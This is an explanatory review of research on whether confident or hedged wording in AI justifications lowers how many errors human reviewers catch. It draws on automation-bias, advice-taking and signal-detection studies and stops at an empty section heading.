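# Does the tone of an AI's justification weaken human review of its recommendations?

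## What a reviewer of AI recommendations does, and how failure is measured

Many AI systems make recommendations that a person, the reviewer, must accept, change or reject before they take effect. Reviewers work in medicine, hiring and criminal justice, and some laws require them. A recommendation usually comes with a justification, which is the text the system gives to support it, whether or not that text reflects how the system reached its output. A justification can persuade through its facts, and it may also persuade through its wording. Researchers have begun to ask whether confident wording leads reviewers to let errors through.

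*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians in roughly this position. Each physician read a question about a skin condition, such as which of two subtypes of rosacea a patient had, and recorded an answer alone. CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then gave its own answer with citations. The physician judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, then made a final decision to keep or change the first answer. CORA was right most of the time, but the physician had to decide whether it was right on each question.

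Oversight here means catching wrong recommendations without rejecting right ones. Accepting every recommendation provides no check, and rejecting every one catches all the errors but makes the system useless. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) also treats oversight as a detection task, and counts both inaccurate and unfair outputs among the things to detect.

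Much of the vocabulary for failure comes from older research on cockpits and hospital software. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both. When the prescribing software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without the software. They also acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. A reviewer of AI recommendations might make an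 omission error by checking only what the AI's treatment advice covers and approving it, even though it leaves out a drug interaction.

Overreliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found competing ways of counting these errors. The oldest treats any accepted wrong recommendation as overreliance, even if the reviewer had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues consider only cases where the reviewer and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. The overreliance formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divides the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements. An overreliance rate of 30% can therefore measure different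 things in different studies.

### Tone, content and presentation

To find out whether wording matters, a researcher has to change the wording and nothing else. Here is an invented justification for a rosacea diagnosis in three versions:

- Hedged: "The papules and pustules on both cheeks may possibly indicate the papulopustular subtype."
- Neutral: "The papules and pustules on both cheeks suggest the papulopustular subtype."
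- Confident: "The papules and pustules on both cheeks clearly indicate the papulopustular subtype."

The tone changes while the observation and the diagnosis stay the same. Tone is the way a justification is worded, with its factual content fixed. It includes stated certainty, which hedges such as "may" and "possibly" lower and boosters such as "clearly" raise. It also includes formality, warmth and command ("Record this as papulopustular").

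Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used this kind of substitution in an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?*. They took step-by-step justifications for moral judgments about pictured scenes, varied the certainty words, and gave each of 800 participants one justification in one tone. The versions differed in length by an average of only 1.5 tokens (words or fragments of words), so length can hardly explain any difference in how people reacted.

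Presentation covers everything about how a recommendation reaches the reviewer, including its tone, length, reasons, sources, confidence scores and layout. Many experiments change several of these together, and a change in tone can easily become a change in content without anyone noticing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested language models as reviewers of restaurant recommendations. Their most elaborate justification included a statement that the system had re-examined the evidence on price and confirmed that the restaurant met the user's budget. This was false for some of the restaurants. The statement is a factual claim that a reviewer can check against the reviews, even though it reads like reassurance, so its effect is not an effect of tone.

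Checking a recommendation independently takes a reviewer time and effort. A link to the right page of a guideline may reduce both, but replacing "suggest" with "clearly indicate" changes neither. If reviewers check less after that change in wording, they do so even though checking is no harder and they have the same facts.

A fair objection to the whole distinction is that certainty is itself information. "May indicate" and "clearly indicate" express different probabilities. If a system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated certainty matches how often its statements are true, a reviewer with limited time does well to check the hedged recommendations more closely than the confident ones. Park and colleagues address this by assigning tone at random, so that confident wording accompanies flawed reasoning about as often as hedged wording does. Participants therefore gain nothing by checking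 confident recommendations less carefully, but they can't know this. The experiment can show that tone influences people when it carries no information. Whether a reviewer at work is wrong to be influenced depends on how well calibrated the particular system is.

### Agreement, trust and reliance

Researchers have measured the reviewer's response in at least half a dozen ways, and the choice affects what they can conclude.

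Agreement is the easiest measure to collect. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of decisions that match the system's. A related measure, the switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the system's answer. Park and colleagues instead asked participants to rate their agreement with the model's judgment on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. To measure error detection, the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

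Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a reviewer puts the chance that a lesion is malignant at 20%, reads an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40%, they have moved halfway to the AI's estimate and given its advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it outright. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies of advice typically report a mean weight of 0.3, so people favour their own judgment. But the mean can hide complete deference, because it is 0.3 both when everyone moves three-tenths of the way and when three people in ten adopt the advice completely and the other seven ignore it.

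Weight of advice also doesn't account for whether the advice was right, and neither does the switch fraction. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures describe how people rely on AI, but not whether that reliance is appropriate. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, therefore used two measures from Schemmer and colleagues alongside weight of advice.

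Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which reviewers switched to the AI's answer, out of those where they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept their answer, out of those where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. In the CORA experiment, physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right in 171 decisions. They switched in 110 of these, so relative AI reliance was 64.3%. They were initially right and CORA was wrong in 48 decisions, and they kept their answer in 31, so relative self-reliance was 64.6%. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both measures, while one who always deferred to the AI would score 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance.

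Together, these two figures are based on 219 of the 736 decisions. In the rest, the physician and CORA started out both right or both wrong. Leaving those decisions out makes sense if the aim is to isolate the advice's effect on people's answers, but it also leaves out errors that the reviewer and the AI share from the start, which matter for oversight.

Both measures also need a first answer from the reviewer, recorded before the recommendation appears. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. A reviewer at work may never form one, because the recommendation is already on the screen when the case opens. Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* raises the possibility that people perceive advice differently once they have committed to their own answer.

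Trust ratings and agreement rates are popular because they are easy to collect, but neither can show by itself that oversight got worse. If reviewers accept 72% of recommendations with neutral wording and 79% with confident wording, the extra recommendations they accept could be wrong ones that they should have caught. They could equally be sound ones that reviewers would otherwise have rejected for no good reason, in which case oversight has improved. To tell which, researchers have to split the results by whether the AI was right.

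*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it helps to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. Adding explanations to AI advice raised average appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations' effect on how often participants followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When advice is usually right, explanations can raise average appropriate reliance just by making people more likely to follow any advice.

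Trust ratings measure behaviour even less directly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* found that participants' dependence on an automated aid rose and fell with its reliability, but their trust ratings did not change. The most direct evidence on tone comes from Park and colleagues, who found that confident wording made participants less likely to report an error but hardly changed their trust and agreement ratings, so the ratings alone would have suggested that tone had no effect.

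### Sensitivity and criterion

Counting caught errors doesn't show why a reviewer is catching fewer of them. The reviewer may have become worse at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or may tell them apart as well as before but have become less willing to object to any recommendation.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. Imagine that each recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong ones arouse more on average, but there is overlap, since some wrong recommendations look fine and some right ones look odd. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging a recommendation, measured from the midpoint between the averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which assume that both groups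 have the same spread:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, here the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer flags. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of right recommendations that the reviewer flags. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the centre, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.2) is about −0.84.

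Suppose a reviewer sees 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. With neutral wording, the reviewer flags 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The table compares this with two possible results of making the wording confident.

| | Wrong ones flagged (of 20) | Right ones flagged (of 80) | Accepted (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 12 (60%) | 16 (20%) | 72 | 76 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
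| Confident wording, criterion shifts | 10 (50%) | 11 (13.7%) | 79 | 79 | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| Confident wording, sensitivity falls | 10 (50%) | 16 (20%) | 74 | 74 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

In the criterion case, the reviewer tells good recommendations from bad ones exactly as well as before but needs more suspicion to object. Misses rise from 8 to 10 and false alarms fall from 16 to 11. The reviewer now makes 79 correct decisions instead of 76, so overall accuracy rises even though more errors get through. Oversight is worse on balance if a missed error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm, which is very likely true in drug prescribing but may not be in sorting restaurant recommendations.

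When sensitivity falls, misses also rise from 8 to 10, but the reviewer still raises 16 false alarms. Oversight is therefore worse however misses and false alarms are weighed against each other. The criterion also moves slightly, because c is measured from a midpoint that has shifted. A researcher who looked only at the wrong recommendations would see the share caught drop from 60% to 50% in both cases.

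Experiments have produced results like the criterion case. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help, in one of several formats, from an AI that was 70% accurate. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they declared the theme present, with c lower by 0.19 for a bare recommendation and by 0.34 for a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller infer that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their participants came from an online panel and the expertise was in word puzzles, so I would not extend that inference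 to radiologists.

The criterion can also shift towards objection. The language-model reviewers that Chen and colleagues tested caught nearly every planted error, however elaborate the justification was. But longer accounts of checking made them more likely to reject correct recommendations, and the share that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. People may well react differently.

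The sign of c depends on what a study counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following right advice as a hit, so a positive c there means reluctance to accept advice, whereas in the table above it means reluctance to object. Across ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right (relative AI reliance) and resisted it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong (relative self-reliance). These rates convert to a d′ of about 0.43, with a strong lean towards keeping one's own answer. The same conversion for the CORA physicians gives a d′ of about 0.74 and almost no lean. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the CORA questions offered more than two options, but it is evidence against the idea that people simply defer to machines.

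The precision of all these estimates depends on the number of wrong recommendations behind them, which is often small. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 60% will often catch anywhere from 10 to 14 errors out of 20, so the drop from 12 to 10 in the table would mean little for one person on one day. The CORA figure for relative self-reliance, based on 48 decisions, has a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%. Right recommendations are just as necessary, because they are needed to measure how often reviewers report errors that aren't there. Park and colleagues gave some participants reasoning with no planted flaw, and 15.5% of them reported an error anyway. Without a rate of that kind for each tone, a fall in detection could mean either that reviewers became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or that they became less willing to report errors at all.

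## Theory and older experiments on confident advisers and automated aids

Psychologists studied confident advisers, and aviation researchers studied cockpit alerts, long before language models wrote justifications. Their experiments suggest several ways tone could affect a reviewer. A reviewer may take confidence as evidence that the adviser is right, or may feel less need to check text that reads smoothly. A reviewer with limited time may spend less of it on recommendations that sound safe. These explanations lead to different predictions about when tone should have an effect and what should remove that effect.

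### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

The confidence heuristic is psychologists' term for the habit of judging advice by how confident the adviser is. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the last two, confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought the advisers were.

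This result is slightly ambiguous because a stock either rises or it doesn't. When a stock rises, an adviser who gave it a 95% chance was closer to the outcome than one who said 70%, so students may have been rewarding closeness as well as confidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, avoided this problem by asking people to estimate a quantity. Participants looked at photographs of people from the shoulders up and spread probabilities over ten-pound bands of body weight. They then read an adviser's estimate, for example that the adviser was 65% confident that the weight was between 90 and 99 pounds, and could revise their own. This task allowed the researchers to vary an adviser's accuracy and confidence separately, and they assigned the combinations at random. Confident advisers averaged 95% certainty and unconfident ones 30%.

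In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. After this feedback, an adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimates. They moved 84% of the way towards the estimates of accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards those of inaccurate ones. Participants rated inaccurate advisers as less credible if they had been confident (2.23 out of 5) than if they had not (2.84).

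In the second experiment, some of the 377 participants did not see the true weights. These participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference. They rated a confident, accurate adviser as less credible than did participants who could see that the adviser was accurate (3.54 compared with 4.41), yet the two groups moved about equally far towards the advice.

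Another group could buy feedback on the adviser's accuracy with one ticket in a $100 prize draw. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser did so, against 53% of those with an unconfident one. Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisers were far more persuasive (83% against 42%), while among those who did, confidence had no effect. That last comparison is weak evidence because participants chose whether to buy, and those who did may already have been more sceptical. The feedback also arrived after the final estimate, so participants could use it to judge the adviser's track record but not to correct that estimate. The experiment therefore shows that confidence makes people less inclined to monitor an adviser, which is similar to checking an individual recommendation but not the same. The advisers also stated their confidence as a percentage, which may affect people differently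 from a word like "clearly".

Confidence can also backfire. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which two witnesses testified about a car accident, one confidently and one not. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that people infer how well a witness's confidence matches their accuracy.

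This is a sensible response to the evidence, because two errors in a row count heavily against a confident adviser but hardly at all against an unsure one. If advisers are well calibrated and their errors are independent, an adviser who claims 95% certainty should be wrong twice in a row in about 1 in 400 pairs of estimates, while one who claims 30% certainty should be wrong twice in about half of them.

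MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people presume confidence is a valid cue until they learn otherwise. Not everyone makes this presumption. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people inclined to reflective thinking see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. It also reports that advisers can seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence falls. An AI that sometimes hedged could therefore make its confident statements more persuasive, although these experiments concerned forecasters. People may also have to learn to use calibration as a cue. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, but children of five and six did not.

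If reviewers treat tone as evidence of accuracy, tone should matter most where they rarely find out whether the AI was right, and noticing a few confident errors should weaken or reverse the effect. Many reviewers get little such feedback. For example, a recruiter who accepts an AI's advice to reject an applicant will probably never learn how the applicant would have performed.

### When confident wording is informative

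Relying on tone is a mistake only if tone is a poor guide. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and uses confident wording in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, the numbers are:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 64 | 8 | 72 | 89% |
| No confident wording | 16 | 12 | 28 | 57% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

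Confident wording raises the chance that a recommendation is right from 80% to 89%, and its absence lowers the chance to 57%. These figures follow from Bayes' rule. Before the reviewer reads the justification, the odds that the recommendation is right are 4 to 1. Confident wording is twice as common in right answers as in wrong ones (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds to 8 to 1. Its absence is a third as common in right answers as in wrong ones (20% against 60%), so it cuts the odds to 4 to 3.

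How informative the tone is depends on the ratio between the rates of confident wording in right and wrong answers. If the system used confident wording in 70% of both, the ratio would be 1 and every recommendation would still have an 80% chance of being right, however it sounded. Tone also gives the reviewer no information if the system always sounds confident or always hedges.

Even when tone is informative, many errors still sound confident. In the example, 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations do, so a reviewer who accepted every confident recommendation without checking it would miss at least 40% of the errors. The reviewer also has to know whether a case is ordinary or unusual. Suppose the system is right only half the time on unusual cases, but its rates of confident wording for right and for wrong recommendations stay the same. A confident recommendation then has a 67% chance of being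 right, and a reviewer who has learned from ordinary cases to expect 89% will be too trusting on the cases that most need review.

### Empty reasons and familiar forms

People may respond to the form of a message without weighing it as evidence. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters approached people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. They gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was small, because the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, the empty reason worked almost as well as the real one, with 93% and 94% agreeing, compared with 60% when no reason was given. When the favour was large, the empty reason had no effect, with 24% agreeing whether they heard it or no reason, compared with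 42% for the real reason.

The groups were small, so the jump from 60% to 93% was a difference between 9 people out of 15 and 14 out of 15. For large favours, the advantage of a real reason was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The request with an empty reason may also just have sounded more polite, and doing someone a favour is different from judging whether a claim is true. Still, approving a routine recommendation resembles doing a small favour in that it takes one click and seldom has visible consequences. A reviewer might therefore accept a justification because it is there, without asking whether it supports the recommendation.

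A less famous experiment in the same paper comes closer to tone. Ellen Langer's team mailed a pointless questionnaire to 40 physicians and 40 people picked from the telephone directory. The cover letter either requested or demanded its return, and was either signed or unsigned. The researchers expected a signed request or an unsigned demand to look normal to readers with a lot of professional correspondence. Among physicians, 55% returned the questionnaire when the letter took one of these forms and 32% when it did not. Among people from the telephone directory, the pattern was reversed, with return rates of 20% and 37%. Langer's team attributed the reversal to the groups' experience of different kinds of letters.

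That explanation came after the results were known, and with about 20 people in each group the pattern could easily be due to chance. But if it holds, familiarity with a professional form may make people more responsive to messages that use it. Someone who reads radiology reports every day might be less critical than a layperson of a justification laid out like one, which is a reason for caution about applying results from lay participants to experts.

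Psychologists often explain behaviour like this with dual process theory, which distinguishes quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) summarises the theory as one account of why people accept wrong AI advice. Applied to tone, the theory would suggest that readers slow down for awkward sentences but not for ones that read easily. Reviewers should then scrutinise a smoothly written, hedged justification less than a clumsy, confident one. This effect should also persist after they learn that the system's confidence doesn't indicate accuracy, because the effect doesn't depend on their beliefs about accuracy.

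None of the experiments in this section varied ease of reading by itself, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Ease of reading is also unlikely to explain the effect of changing a word or two, since "clearly indicate" is hardly easier to read than "may indicate". It is more likely to matter when an AI replaces a terse note with several polished paragraphs, but that changes much more than tone.

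### Automated aids in the cockpit and the laboratory

Research on automated aids shows how much people defer to recommendations that come without persuasive prose. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic laboratory experiment in 1999, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes its design. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

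Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though they could have seen from the gauges or the map that each one was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

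Participants who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who worked alone. They did worse only on the events where the aid failed.

Participants followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was 94%. Excessive faith in the aid therefore can't fully explain these errors. People who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), but commission errors were more strongly correlated with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (0.66). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists several explanations for the results, including a preference for the least effort and the tendency to work less hard when sharing a task. It also raises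 the possibility that people see the computer as an authority. A commanding tone might strengthen that effect, but the experiment did not vary how the aid phrased its instructions.

Experienced pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), professional pilots flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today describes pilot trials from this line of research in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though they had been reminded before flying that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

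The pilots' stated knowledge was correct, but they didn't act on it, which is a reason for caution about relying on surveys of professionals. However, their situation differs from a typical review. A pilot who suspects an engine fire has to act quickly, and ignoring a true alert could be far worse than shutting down a sound engine. Someone reviewing a hiring recommendation has more time and no comparable reason to follow it before checking it.

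Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of automation research concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. However, training helped somewhat in a second experiment in Skitka's report, which compared three sets of instructions for 144 students working alone or in pairs. Students told that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, who also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, still followed 2.59, or 43%, and the explanation had no measurable effect on omission errors. Having a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

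For half of the participants, Skitka also had the aid add the word "Verify" to every instruction, without changing the facts in the message. The added word made no measurable difference to either kind of error. This comparison is probably the closest these older experiments on automated aids came to testing tone. Because "Verify" appeared on every message, it couldn't help anyone pick out the doubtful ones, so the result doesn't show that hedging is useless.

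Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make these errors, and that training, a popular response, doesn't address all the causes. A reviewer might miss a problem because of misplaced trust in the AI, a heavy workload, or an alert that drew attention elsewhere. Workload alone is an unlikely explanation in Skitka's experiment, because the control group had the same joystick task and missed almost nothing, but hospitals and offices usually have no such control group for comparison.

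### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat accepting advice without checking it as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. A simple version of the idea is that a reviewer should check a recommendation when

(1 − p) × d × L > k

where p is the chance that the recommendation is right, d is the chance that a check would expose an error, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and k is the cost of the check.

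Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and always exposes an error, and each missed error later takes 60 minutes to fix. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of error is above one in six, or about 17%. In the earlier example, the chance of error was 11% with confident wording and 43% without, so the reviewer should check only the recommendations without confident wording. The table compares this policy with the alternatives for 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong.

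| Policy | Minutes checking | Errors missed | Minutes putting errors right | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Skip confident ones, informative tone | 280 | 8 | 480 | 760 |
| Skip confident ones, uninformative tone | 300 | 14 | 840 | 1,140 |

The last row assumes that the system uses confident wording in 70% of both right and wrong answers. Compared with checking everything, the policy that saves 240 minutes with an informative system wastes 140 minutes with an uninformative one, and the two systems may look the same to the reviewer. If each missed error took 120 minutes to fix, checking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above about 8%, and the reviewer should check everything even when tone is informative.

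Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the correct one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Showing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but it reduced this overreliance in the largest, on a 50 × 50 grid. Following a drawn path until it hits a wall takes much less work than solving a maze of that size alone.

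Two further experiments varied how easy the explanation was to use. One version gave the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which participants had to trace themselves. Another changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall. Explanations that took less effort to use reduced overreliance more. In a separate experiment, overreliance also fell when participants could earn more for correct answers, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

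The comparison between words and a drawn line shows that presentation can affect how many errors people catch even when the facts are the same, since both convey the same path. Confident wording doesn't make checking any easier, though, so on the cost-benefit account tone can matter only if it changes how likely an error seems or how much the reviewer thinks is at stake. The effect of tone should therefore be largest when checking is only just worthwhile, and should disappear when a glance is enough to expose an error. The maze experiments didn't test this, because the researchers deliberately removed cues that might affect trust and called the AI's answers "suggestions" throughout.

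The effort account and the confidence heuristic also predict different patterns of errors. A reviewer who skips a check loses the information that would have separated wrong recommendations from right ones, so sensitivity should fall. A reviewer who makes the same checks but accepts confident recommendations on weaker evidence should mainly show a shift in criterion. The same person could show both effects, since taking confidence as evidence of accuracy is a reason to skip the check.

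Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, claiming that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that its faithfulness to the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant. They compare a good explanation to the certificate for a hard computational problem. Finding a path through a maze may take a long search, but checking a proposed path is quick. The help can be one-sided, because a path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's route is wrong but not that no other route exists.

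To support the claim, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation made verification possible and whether people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. All five results with verifiable explanations showed such an improvement. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such improvement. The remaining three did, but people in those cases had done just as well when given only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld made the classification themselves after the outcomes were published, however, and the tasks differed in many other ways. Their standard is also demanding, because an explanation could help a reviewer catch errors without making the pair better than the AI alone.

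Many of the tasks in their list give a reviewer little to verify. If an AI recommends keeping a defendant in custody because of a high risk of reoffending, the reviewer can check that the criminal record is accurate and consider whether the factors that drove the prediction are relevant. But the outcome lies in the future, and a list of factors can't establish whether the prediction is right. Beyond those checks, the reviewer has little to go on except general experience with the system and how sure the justification sounds.

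## Experiments that change only the wording of an AI's justification

Predictions of reoffending are a good test of tone's effect if tone matters most when a reviewer has little else to go on. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) asked 215 online workers to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely ten defendants from a Florida database were to commit another crime within two years. Everyone rated the same defendants three times. In the first round, they saw only a profile with details such as age, charge and prior offences. In the second, they also saw an AI's risk score and its reasons, worded neutrally. In the third, the score and reasons stayed the same, but they were worded in a randomly chosen tone: formal, authoritative, casual, humorous, or neutral again.

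The neutral justification for a 51-year-old charged with drunk driving stated that the offence raised the risk slightly "but not significantly". In the authoritative version, the added risk "remains insignificant". The humorous version described the defendant as "more into knitting than committing crimes".

Tone made no measurable difference to the ratings (p = 0.95; chance alone would produce differences at least this large 95% of the time). People who read a new tone changed their ratings between the second and third rounds about as much as people who read the same neutral text again. The researchers measured the size of each change regardless of its direction, so opposite reactions to the same tone can't have cancelled out. Tone had some effect on how confident people were in their own ratings (p = 0.042), but no two tones differed reliably.

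This result is weaker evidence against an effect of tone than one might conclude from the p-value. Only 39 people read the authoritative version and 59 the repeated neutral one, so a direct comparison had at best a two-in-three chance of detecting even a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). Participants had also already rated every defendant twice, once with the AI's score shown, so firmer prose alongside the same score gave them little reason to reconsider. The researchers used only cases where the AI's score agreed with the one in the database, so there were no planted errors for participants to catch.

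In a second experiment by the same team, 338 people rated their agreement with positions on controversial topics, such as mandatory vaccination at work, and read AI-generated arguments in favour. Tone affected agreement (p = 0.002) because readers of humorous arguments moved away from the position compared with readers of neutral, formal or authoritative ones. One humorous argument described the cancellation of student debt by the government as "a financial spa day" for graduates. Authoritative wording did not differ significantly from neutral wording in its effect, even though it also made stronger claims. For example, cancelling debt "can reduce" financial stress in the neutral text and "will decisively reduce" it in the authoritative text.

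In a third task, 292 people read AI-written advertisements for fictional films and rated how much they wanted to see them. Tone had no significant overall effect (p = 0.18). Older participants responded better to formal advertisements and worse to romantic ones, with correlations of about 0.3 and −0.3. Okoso and colleagues tested many combinations of tone, age, gender and personality and found no effect for most of them, so these correlations are little more than leads for further research.

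### Confident wording and reports of errors

In the experiment on moral judgments described earlier, Park and colleagues planted errors to test whether tone hides them. They had GPT-4 write step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict on each of 400 scenarios, which consisted of a picture and a short description. In three of the four reasoning conditions, they then introduced an error with a single edit. They deleted a step that the verdict depended on (an omission), reversed one so that it clashed with the rest (a contradiction), or added a detail that was not in the picture (a hallucination). Separately, they varied whether the verdict matched the majority view of human annotators. GPT-4 then inserted hedges, boosters or more moderate words into the text.

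The 800 participants never learned whether the verdicts were right. The share who reported a factual or logical error was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording.

Agreement and trust barely changed. An earlier version of the paper splits these ratings by whether the verdict was right. When it was right, average agreement on the seven-point scale was 5.11 with neutral wording and 4.97 with confident wording. When it was wrong, the averages were 2.52 and 2.46. Trust ratings differed even less.

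If the researchers divided participants equally, about 267 people saw each tone. The 9.9-point fall in reported errors from hedged to confident wording is then larger than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.02), but the 6.5-point fall from neutral to confident wording is not (p is about 0.13). These are rough calculations from the raw percentages. Park and colleagues report significant effects from a regression that also accounts for scenario, verdict and type of error, which should make the comparison more precise.

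The evidence that hedging helps is less consistent. In the earlier version of the paper, hedged wording produced slightly fewer error reports than neutral wording, by 1.9 points for right verdicts and 0.8 points for wrong ones. In the later version, it produced 3.4 points more than neutral wording. Confident wording produced the fewest error reports in both versions. The difference between hedged and neutral wording may be small and unstable partly because the neutral texts used words like "likely" and "probably", which already express some doubt.

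### Less able to spot errors, or less willing to report them?

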